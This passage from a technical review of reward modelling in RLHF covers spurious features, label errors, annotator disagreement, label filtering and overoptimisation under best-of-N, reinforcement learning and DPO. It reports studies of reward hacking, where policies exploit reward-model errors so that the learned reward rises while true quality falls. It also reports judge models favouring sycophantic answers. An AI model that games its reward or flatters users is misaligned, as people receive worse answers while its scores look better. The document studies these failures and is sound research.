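Some of Moya and colleagues' simulations fit this interpretation. Their formula predicted the spurious weight well when they drew the differences between winners and losers directly from a chosen distribution, without simulating a labeller. With a correction for large score differences, it also predicted the weight well when a simulated labeller's choices depended on the spurious features. When the choices depended only on causal features, the spurious weight rose early in training and then gradually fell, but it was still above the predicted value after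 15,000 steps.

Another simulation suggests the opposite. The labels again depended only on causal features, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious ones. When the researchers reversed this correlation in the test data, accuracy stayed just below chance, even with 50,000 training pairs. The simulation limited the overall size of the weights, which can make it optimal to spread weight across correlated features. That limit alone should still leave accuracy above chance, so another condition probably failed too.

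Real reward models are unlikely to meet all four conditions. The 800 pairs show how much this can matter:

| Reward model | Bonus for being correct | Bonus for being longer |
|---|---|---|
| Length is the only input | none | 1.39 |
| Correctness and length are inputs | 2.20 | 0 |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Correctness and length, but correctness is wrong in 20% of pairs | 0.74 | 1.18 |

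The last row is probably the most relevant to language models. Measuring a long answer's length is easier than checking whether the answer is correct. A reward model that misjudges correctness in one pair in five gets the lowest loss by giving length a larger bonus than correctness. It will then prefer a longer answer even when it classifies the shorter one as correct. More pairs of the same kind won't change this, but a reward model that is better at checking answers would rely less on length.

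Moya and colleagues' experiments with neural networks show that heavy reliance on spurious features occurs in practice. They trained a small network on features mixed together so that it could not access the causal ones separately, then tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, whereas guessing would give 50%.

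In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, was fine-tuned to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as lobby size and building age did not affect quality but had a 0.99 correlation with it in the training data. Accuracy was 92% on similar test pairs, 74% when the correlation was absent and 64% when it was reversed. With a correlation that high, the training data contained few exceptions, which could explain much of the drop whether or not it would persist with unlimited data.

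### Biases in current language reward models

Features of ordinary text aren't labelled as causal or spurious, so measuring a bias requires changing one feature and asking people whether the change matters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote each response to increase one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids confusing the feature's effect with other effects of rewriting.

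The researchers collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature, with three people judging each pair. They compared the majority vote with the choices of four open reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and of three commercial language models acting as judges. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

- **Structure:** the models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, because people usually preferred it too.
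- **Length:** the models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time.
- **Jargon and vagueness:** the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, so a coin flip would have matched people better.
- **Sycophancy:** the reward models chose the more agreeable version about as often as people did. The language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

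The result for structure shows that a strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily a bias. People may want it, at least for the test questions. With only 100 pairs per feature, each human preference rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, where other properties stayed roughly the same, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Causal confusion would produce this pattern. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary text, and people mildly dislike jargon without expertise.

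The small bonus a reward model learns from an imbalance of 54.4% is enough to decide a pair when everything else is equal. A reward model whose only input was jargon would learn a bonus of ln(54.4/45.6) = 0.18, and would then pick the version with more jargon every time. These percentages count how often a version won and ignore the margin, so they don't measure how much reward a policy could gain by adding jargon.

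### Planting a spurious feature

Reward models start from language models that may already favour certain styles, so an imbalance in the training data doesn't prove that the data caused the bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tested the effect of the data more directly by planting a spurious feature. In a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, they put the words "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they put the phrase before 30% of both, so that it no longer predicted which response was chosen.

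The phrase appears only on the chosen response in 64% of training pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and only on the rejected one in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). When just one response has the phrase, that response wins 16 times out of 17, which corresponds to a reward bonus of ln 16 = 2.77. The example is designed to break the first of the four conditions. The phrase doesn't affect quality, but it helps predict the label even when quality is known, so even a perfect fit to unlimited data would reward it.

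A standard reward model trained on the altered data was right on 59.2% of test pairs from the same dataset, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase. On other datasets, average accuracy fell by 5.8 points to 53.9%. In 42% of the test pairs from the same dataset, only one response has the phrase. If the phrase decided all of those pairs, accuracy on them would be 50%, and overall accuracy would be about 62% if accuracy on the rest stayed at 70.6%. Because the actual accuracy was lower, the reward model seems to have also become worse at judging the remaining pairs, perhaps because the phrase had already explained so many of the training labels. Some of the loss may instead come from the starting language model, which Yang and colleagues had also trained to use the phrase.

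## Errors in the labels and in the assumed model of human choice

In the robot experiments above, the labels were all correct because the researchers generated them from the true reward. Real labels come from people, who make random mistakes, share biases, disagree with each other, and know things that aren't in the reward model's input. They may also turn their values into choices by a different rule from the one the reward model assumes. In all these cases, a reward model can fit the labels well and still learn the wrong reward.

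### Random mistakes and shared bias

Random mistakes do little harm if there are enough labels. In the 800 hypothetical pairs from the previous section, one label in ten was wrong, but the reward model still gave no bonus for length.

Now suppose long answers impress the labellers. They pick the correct response 95% of the time when it is longer, but only 70% of the time when it is shorter. The best-fitting reward model adds 1.90 for being correct and 1.05 for being longer. More labels from the same people wouldn't correct this, and held-out labels would share the bias. This differs from causal confusion because length did influence the labels.

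Some bias in the labels is deliberate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that when annotators think their answers will shape a system, they sometimes override their own judgement to teach it norms they favour.

With limited data, even random mistakes can lead to bad policies. Tien and colleagues compared a perfect simulated labeller with four imperfect ones:

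- One chose at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives.
- One gave less weight to the earlier moments of a run.
- One skipped pairs in which both runs were poor.
- One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies trained on them did much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another that was trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

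The first of these labellers gave the most surprising result, because it chose exactly as the reward model assumed and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. In Feeding, the reward learned from its labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than the one learned from perfect labels (an EPIC distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130). Adding more of these noisy labels also seemed to make the policy worse, even though noisy choices carry extra information in theory.

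### Judgements that rest on something hidden

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. For example, a labeller may reject an answer because it names last year's prime minister, but the reward model's input doesn't include the date.

Tien and colleagues tested this in a further Feeding experiment by hiding the information about the food. With all the relevant inputs, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without the food information, success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reward model had put too much weight on irrelevant joint movements and on the spoon's position, which was still among its inputs.

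A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the policy didn't need to see the food. The reward model failed because its inputs didn't show why one run was better than another. Unlike the damage from noise, this failure was visible before any policy training, because the EPIC distance on the training data was 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the reward model had the full inputs. Adding transformed clips with the same inputs can't supply the missing information.

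### Summed reward or regret

As described earlier, the usual model for robot clips compares their total rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σr(A) − Σr(B))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible choices. Let V\*(s) be the most reward that a policy can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) the most it can expect if it first takes action a. Then

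regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

where the sum runs over all the moments in a clip. If actions have no random effects, regret simplifies to V\*(start) − (summed reward + V\*(end)).

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination. Each step has a reward of -1 and arriving adds 50, so the highest possible total reward from the start is 45. In clip A, the van drives two steps towards the destination. In clip B, it drives two steps away and picks up a coin worth 1.

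| Clip | Summed reward | Best total still available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the destination | −2 | 47 | 0 |
| B: away, with a coin | −1 | 43 | 3 |

The summed-reward model predicts that 27% of people will prefer A, and the regret model predicts 95%. If people do prefer A, a reward model trained on the assumption of summed reward can fit their choices only by learning rewards that differ from the true ones, perhaps by giving coins too low a reward.

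Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game of this kind, including its rewards, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted the answers with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement over summed reward is modest, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the answer people chose from 54% to 57%.

The researchers then learned rewards from the answers. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, its policies did worse than acting at random.

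Summed reward has another problem in tasks that can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any predicted preference between clips of equal length, but it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1, so the best policy becomes driving around forever. The regret model avoids this because the shift changes which actions are best, and so changes the predicted preferences. However, the regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, and fitting it requires estimating the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward.

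The two models make the same predictions when the comparison is between complete answers to a single prompt. Both answers start from the same point and have no future reward after they end, so only their own rewards differ. The choice between the models matters more for robots and for language models that work over many steps.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the opposite approach of getting people to answer as the assumed model predicts. Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret moved their answers towards the corresponding model's predictions, but this isn't practical because it requires knowing the true reward. Training people to calculate either quantity also worked when they were tested on the same game. In a new game, the training worked for summed reward but not for regret, possibly because calculating regret had tired people out.

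An easier option is to reword the question. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by summed reward, or with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. Both shifts in people's choices were small, and only the first was statistically significant. Each group had just nine people. In a game with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved people significantly towards regret instead.

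Getting people's choices to match the assumed model more closely also doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. People trained to choose by summed reward followed that model more closely than untrained people did, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse policies. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the model can't distinguish between rewards that differ by a constant.

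### Several groups, one reward

Pooling labels from people who disagree is another case of hidden context, because the reward model's input doesn't identify who made each choice. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A > B > C and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. Nobody makes mistakes, and labellers compare every pair equally often. The best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

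| Choice | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | All labellers | Prediction of the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 100% | 0% | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The learned order is B > A > C, which neither group holds, and it puts B above A although most people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that with unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly and no restriction on the scores, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. Here B wins 70% of its comparisons, A 60% and C 20%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real training only approximates this rule, because the data cover few of the possible pairs and the reward model has to generalise across prompts.

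B may be a sensible compromise, but the result depends on which pairs are in the data. If labellers had compared only A with B, A would have won. Adding pairs that contain C can therefore reverse the order of A and B without anyone changing their mind, and augmentation can do this by accident. Labellers can also benefit from lying under this rule, since group 1 could put A on top by pretending to like B least.

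Comparisons also omit how much each group cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose leaving the grants out is worth 1 to each of the 80% who don't need them, and including them is worth 10 to each of the other 20%. Including them is better on average (2 against 0.8), but the fitted reward is higher for leaving them out, by ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

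### Modelling several kinds of annotator

One response is to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method detected the conflict between the two criteria without information about which one each labeller had used. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores made the reward model much less likely to give the higher score to jailbroken responses, harmful answers obtained by getting around a chatbot's safety training.

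*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine both the average score and its spread. To fix this, it adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, showing whether the response's quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. In the experiments, these labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so they could carry those models' biases.

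*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines four reward "experts" for robots, with weights that depend on the clip. On simulated walking and running tasks with labels from 100 people, policies trained with it scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for an otherwise identical model with one expert. The advantage almost disappeared with labels from only 10 people, which suggests that the experts help with disagreement between labelers. But because the weights don't depend on the person, the system still gives each clip one score and can't satisfy two people who want opposite things from it.

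Personal rewards avoid that compromise. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices. They prove that its estimate can remain wrong even with unlimited choices, and they fix this by adding response times, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network, so it doesn't show that choices alone are never enough. With the features they assume, fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person would eventually recover that person's reward, but it would need many more labels from each person.

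### Filtering doubtful labels

Developers can also look for bad labels and remove them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same public dataset of human preferences, shuffled differently for each model, and averaged the models' score differences for each pair of responses. In about 25% of pairs, the response that the labeller had rejected scored higher on average. In one such pair, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeller had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of useful advice.

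GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the 500 most doubtful labels in the validation set, but with 96% of the 500 that the reward models supported most strongly. Training on the most doubtful fifth of the data made reward models worse. Models trained on the next fifth had about 50% accuracy, probably because the two responses in each of those pairs were almost equally good.

A label can be useful even when opinion on the two responses is closely divided. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that it takes 97 labels to estimate an evenly split preference to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They therefore recommend dropping pairs with small score differences, and found that this improved the resulting policies. But even with one label per pair, the average over many similar close pairs still shows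 that opinion is split. Replacing every 60–40 split with the majority's choice would lose that information.

What developers do with doubtful labels also matters. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods by training a language model on the cleaned data and scoring its answers with a gold reward model. The most successful method used a vote among six public reward models and removed pairs whose labels the majority rejected. Flipping those labels instead usually did worse than leaving the data alone:

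| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

The gains may be partly circular, because the gold model may favor the same kinds of responses as the voting models. The results are also erratic. Removing only the pairs that all six models rejected cut the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 3.27, although it should have been the safer choice.

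Filters work best against random errors. When Yuan and colleagues flipped extra labels at random, a method that filtered out suspicious labels lost about 2.5 points for each 10% flipped, while the single-expert model lost 6.8. On robot-arm tasks where the original labels were mostly consistent, the same filter gave no average improvement over a similar model without one. The researchers suspect that it discarded genuinely ambiguous pairs. A filter based on majority opinion could also discard a minority's honest preferences.

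Augmentation doesn't correct wrong labels, because a transformed copy of a wrongly labelled pair repeats the error. If each label has a 16% chance of being wrong, the majority vote of five people who label a pair independently is wrong only about 3% of the time. If a developer instead makes five versions of the pair from one person's label, all five are wrong 16% of the time. The copies may also make the error harder to find, since filters like Wang and colleagues' rely on reward models failing to fit bad labels, and repetition makes those labels easier to fit. Developers should therefore filter pairs before transforming them.

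## How optimising the learned reward widens the gap

Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Some of these are better, but the reward model overrates others. This leads to distribution shift, where the reward model has to score different kinds of responses from those it was trained on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models are typically inaccurate on responses unlike their training data, which are the responses the policy learns to produce.

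### An error in one response out of a hundred

Suppose a policy produces three types of response:

| Type | Share of responses | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1% | −5 | 4 |

The reward model's scores for A and B are exactly right, but it gives C, the worst type, the highest score. Real reward models can make similar errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

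A test on random pairs would barely reveal the problem. Among pairs of different types, 96% compare A with B, and the reward model gets all of those right. Its ranking accuracy is therefore about 96%. Under best-of-N, however, a single C among the N responses always wins:

| N | Chance that C wins | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.02 | 1.66 |
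| 10 | 10% | 2.19 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.27 | −2.44 |

At first, best-of-N mostly replaces B with A, which raises the true reward. But four samples already include an A or a C 94% of the time, so drawing more does little to avoid B, while the chance of drawing a C keeps growing. The true reward peaks at N = 3 and is below its starting level from N = 9 onwards, even though the learned reward rises throughout.

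Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the true rewards would be the same if C had a learned reward of 40. Reinforcement learning is also affected by the size of the error, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). With β = 1, the policy would produce C 10% of the time and get a true reward of 1.07. With β = 0.5, it would produce C 49% of the time and get −1.51. No value of β would raise the true reward by even 0.01, whereas best-of-3 raises it by 0.24.

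### Why the true reward can fall

Choosing the response with the highest score tends to select an overestimate, even if the reward model has no systematic flaw. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

The winner's curse alone doesn't have to make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues consider a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the learned reward rises by some amount, the true reward rises on average by that amount times

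Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real, so optimisation still helps. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring responses, as they do with C. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and then rewards extra length even in answers too long to benefit from it.

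Instead of rising and then falling, the true reward can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, as Khalaf and colleagues note. Under best-of-N, it changes direction at most once as N grows, provided it has at most one peak or trough as the learned reward increases. Khalaf and colleagues present a proof without this condition, but the result can fail without it. Suppose one response in 10,000 belongs to a fourth type, D, with a true reward of 10 and a learned reward of 5. The true reward then peaks at N = 3, falls to about −4.3 at N = 400 as best-of-N selects C more often, and climbs to about 4.5 at N = 10,000 as D replaces C.

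A developer who only watches for a fall in average true reward can also miss a growing problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot policies trained on rewards from visual models, and reports a case where the robot completed its task more often while one kind of failure also became more common.

### The measured curves

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example, in which a new agent trained from scratch on a frozen reward model for an Atari game, as in the retraining test described earlier. The learned reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

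Gao and colleagues were the first to measure such curves systematically for language models, using the gold-model design described earlier. They describe the gain in gold score, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the gain has fallen back to zero. The researchers chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

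The reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 90,000 comparisons. Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α could be kept the same for every size, and only β had to vary.

The amount of data mattered too, but its effect didn't follow such a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation.

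The gold score rose less for a policy with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

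Later work has found the same pattern with more objective measures of quality. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rises and then falls as N grows.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, and judged the summaries with GPT-4. As the KL divergence increased, the models' win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data.

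Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a parabola in d fitted them about as well. The smallest models overoptimised most. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs barely predicted the win rate.

One cause is that DPO's loss doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two labels that rank the first two in opposite orders. If the starting policy makes these two responses equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. Each could have a probability of 50%, or both could be close to 0%, with almost all the probability on the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, DPO and both variants shifted probability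 from the compared responses to unseen ones.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that DPO's theoretical guarantees require data that cover all the policies it might learn. The paper's alternative trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. It outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. This approach should help when the policies assign different probabilities to unfamiliar responses, but not when they all make the same mistake.

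DPO's implicit reward may also be less reliable than a separate reward model on unfamiliar text. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the two were about equally accurate on pairs like those in training. On other datasets, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average, and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that the implicit reward has this weakness because it depends on the probability of the exact words in a response. Raising the reward for one response can leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for a paraphrase. In their experiments, the implicit reward did worse than a separate reward model on paraphrased and translated responses, but as well or better when the test topics changed to maths and code.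 Adding paraphrases to the training data may therefore help DPO more than it helps a separate reward model.

### When more data from the starting policy isn't enough

Collecting more comparisons may not solve the problem if they all come from the starting policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that when a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, the model that best fits the starting policy's responses is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's, even with unlimited data. Training finds the best compromise for the data it has, which may mean large errors on responses that are rare in that data.

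New comparisons between the optimised policy's responses would help more. In the example with A, B and C, only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs from the starting policy compare a C with something else. If both responses in each pair are chosen by best-of-100 sampling, about 464 do. Gao and colleagues recommend periodically collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model. If α and β stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. But labellers have to judge new responses in every round.

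Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new labels by retraining the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. With a policy of 1 billion parameters, their method raised the win rate of its summaries against reference summaries, as judged by a gold model, from 62.9% to 73.6%. Much of the improvement may come from the method's other change, which is to measure the KL penalty from a more recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with a single run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also can't correct errors on responses that are missing from the data.

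### How much more data can help

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. A larger p means more overlap between prompts, so comparisons made for one are more useful for another. If the starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, then

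gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof combines two separate limits:

- **KL divergence:** a standard inequality from information theory shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
- **Data:** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM on average are possible answers to a new prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that fit the prompt. The expected gain from this is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

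Suppose p = 0.01 and K is large enough not to affect the limit. Increasing the dataset from 100,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the limit only from about 3.9σ to 4.5σ. To make full use of the data, K has to be at least log(1 + 2pM), which is 7.6 for the smaller dataset and 9.9 for the larger. Best-of-N reaches these values of K when N is about 5,400 and 54,000, respectively.

The limit on the gain doesn't explain why the true reward falls. In this model, an ideal reward model would score each response at its expected true reward given the data. The policy's average learned reward would then equal its average true reward, so optimising harder would never lower the true reward on average. Overoptimisation happens because actual reward models fall short of this ideal.

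The assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic. A real reward model can learn from a few comparisons that correct code is better than buggy code, then apply this to programs it has never seen. So the formula is not a strict limit for real systems.

To test the predicted relationship, Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score for each reward model. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) form also fitted well for the other model sizes, and when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

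The experiment gives strong evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the same reward model, log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √(log M). The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs per prompt, so the results don't show the effect of adding pairs for the same prompts. They also used the gold model to find the best N, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do.

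### Whether augmented pairs count as comparisons

If a developer uses a fixed program to make ten altered copies of every pair, each with the original label, the copies add no new information about the true reward, so the limit still depends on the original M.

The developer may, however, know that a certain kind of rewording never affects quality, even if the original labels don't show this. The theorem doesn't account for such knowledge, because it treats every response's reward as independent. In practice, this knowledge could make each comparison useful for more responses, much as a larger p would. The formula depends only on the product pM, so even a tenfold increase in p would raise the limit only from 3.9σ to 4.5σ in the example above. The real effect is probably smaller, since ten rewordings of one answer don't provide ten chances to find a better one.

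Augmentation could help much more by bringing a flawed reward model closer to the limit. If the reward model learned to give C its true reward of −5, best-of-100 would earn about 2 instead of −2.44. But the added pairs have to show that C is bad, and altering every pair in the same way leaves C as rare as before. Training on the policy's exploits targets C directly. The theorem doesn't cover this method because it assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs.

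Pairs labelled by another model can count towards M if their labels contain new information about the true reward. But the version of the theorem for noisy labels assumes that errors are independent, and a judge that consistently overrates C would repeat that error in every pair.

Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that retrains the reward model on synthetically labelled responses from the current policy. The method had lower win rates than standard reinforcement learning in three of four settings, including 72.8% against 80.5% in one summarisation test. This is weak evidence against synthetic labels, because they had to write their own version of the method, trained it on fewer samples in the summarisation tests, and ran most settings only once.

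## Transformed copies of labelled pairs, and pairs labelled by the model itself

A developer with only a few hundred human labels can apply them to altered copies of the labelled pairs, or use the reward model to label new pairs. With either method, wrong labels on the added pairs go unnoticed.

### How SURF crops clips and labels new ones

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses both methods. It builds on PEBBLE, an algorithm that trains a simulated robot and its reward model together. In PEBBLE, the robot first explores widely, a teacher then compares clips of its behaviour, and the algorithm rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF mainly changes how the reward model learns. Each training step has four parts:

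1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs, in which each clip is 60 steps long. Pick a length between 45 and 55 steps, cut a stretch of that length from a random place in each clip, and keep the label. Both stretches have the same length because the reward model compares summed rewards.
2. Draw four times as many unlabelled pairs from the robot's past behaviour. If the reward model gives one clip more than a 99% chance of being preferred (99.9% in some tasks), use that prediction as the label. This is a pseudo-label. Ignore the other pairs.
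3. Crop the pseudo-labelled pairs in the same way.
4. Adjust the reward model to lower the combined loss:

loss = L(labelled crops) + λ · L(pseudo-labelled crops)

Here L is the usual logistic loss, and λ, which sets how much the pseudo-labels count, is 1.

The 99% threshold requires the summed rewards of the two clips to differ by ln 99 = 4.6, which over 60 steps is only about 0.08 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1. A pair that passes has little effect on the reward model, since the gradient (one minus the predicted probability of the label) is at most 0.01. Cropping the clips to 50 steps raises this to 0.02 if the difference is spread evenly, because the crop keeps 3.8 of the 4.6. But there are many such pairs, and they all push the reward model further towards what it already predicts.

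Park and colleagues tested SURF on six tasks with a robot arm and three with walking or running robots. A program supplied the labels by comparing true rewards. The arm tasks used 400 to 10,000 labels, and the others used 100 or 1,000. With the same number of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all the arm tasks, and on four of them it matched a policy trained on the true reward. On one of those four, opening a window, SURF needed 400 labels and PEBBLE needed about 2,500.

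When the researchers trained a two-legged walker with 100 labels, cropping and pseudo-labelling each helped, and using both worked best. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. Lowering the confidence threshold to 95% made the results worse, perhaps because more of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

Multiplying the robot's state in the clips by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, but less than cropping did. Adding random noise to the state made the policy worse. Combining either change with cropping gave no further improvement.

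Some of SURF's advantage over PEBBLE may come simply from its longer labelled clips. They had 60 steps before cropping, while PEBBLE's had 50, so each label covered more behaviour. The experiments measured the policies' true reward or success rate, not the accuracy of the reward model. They are good evidence that the learned reward became more useful for training, but they don't show how many of the copied labels or pseudo-labels were correct.

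### What a crop can remove

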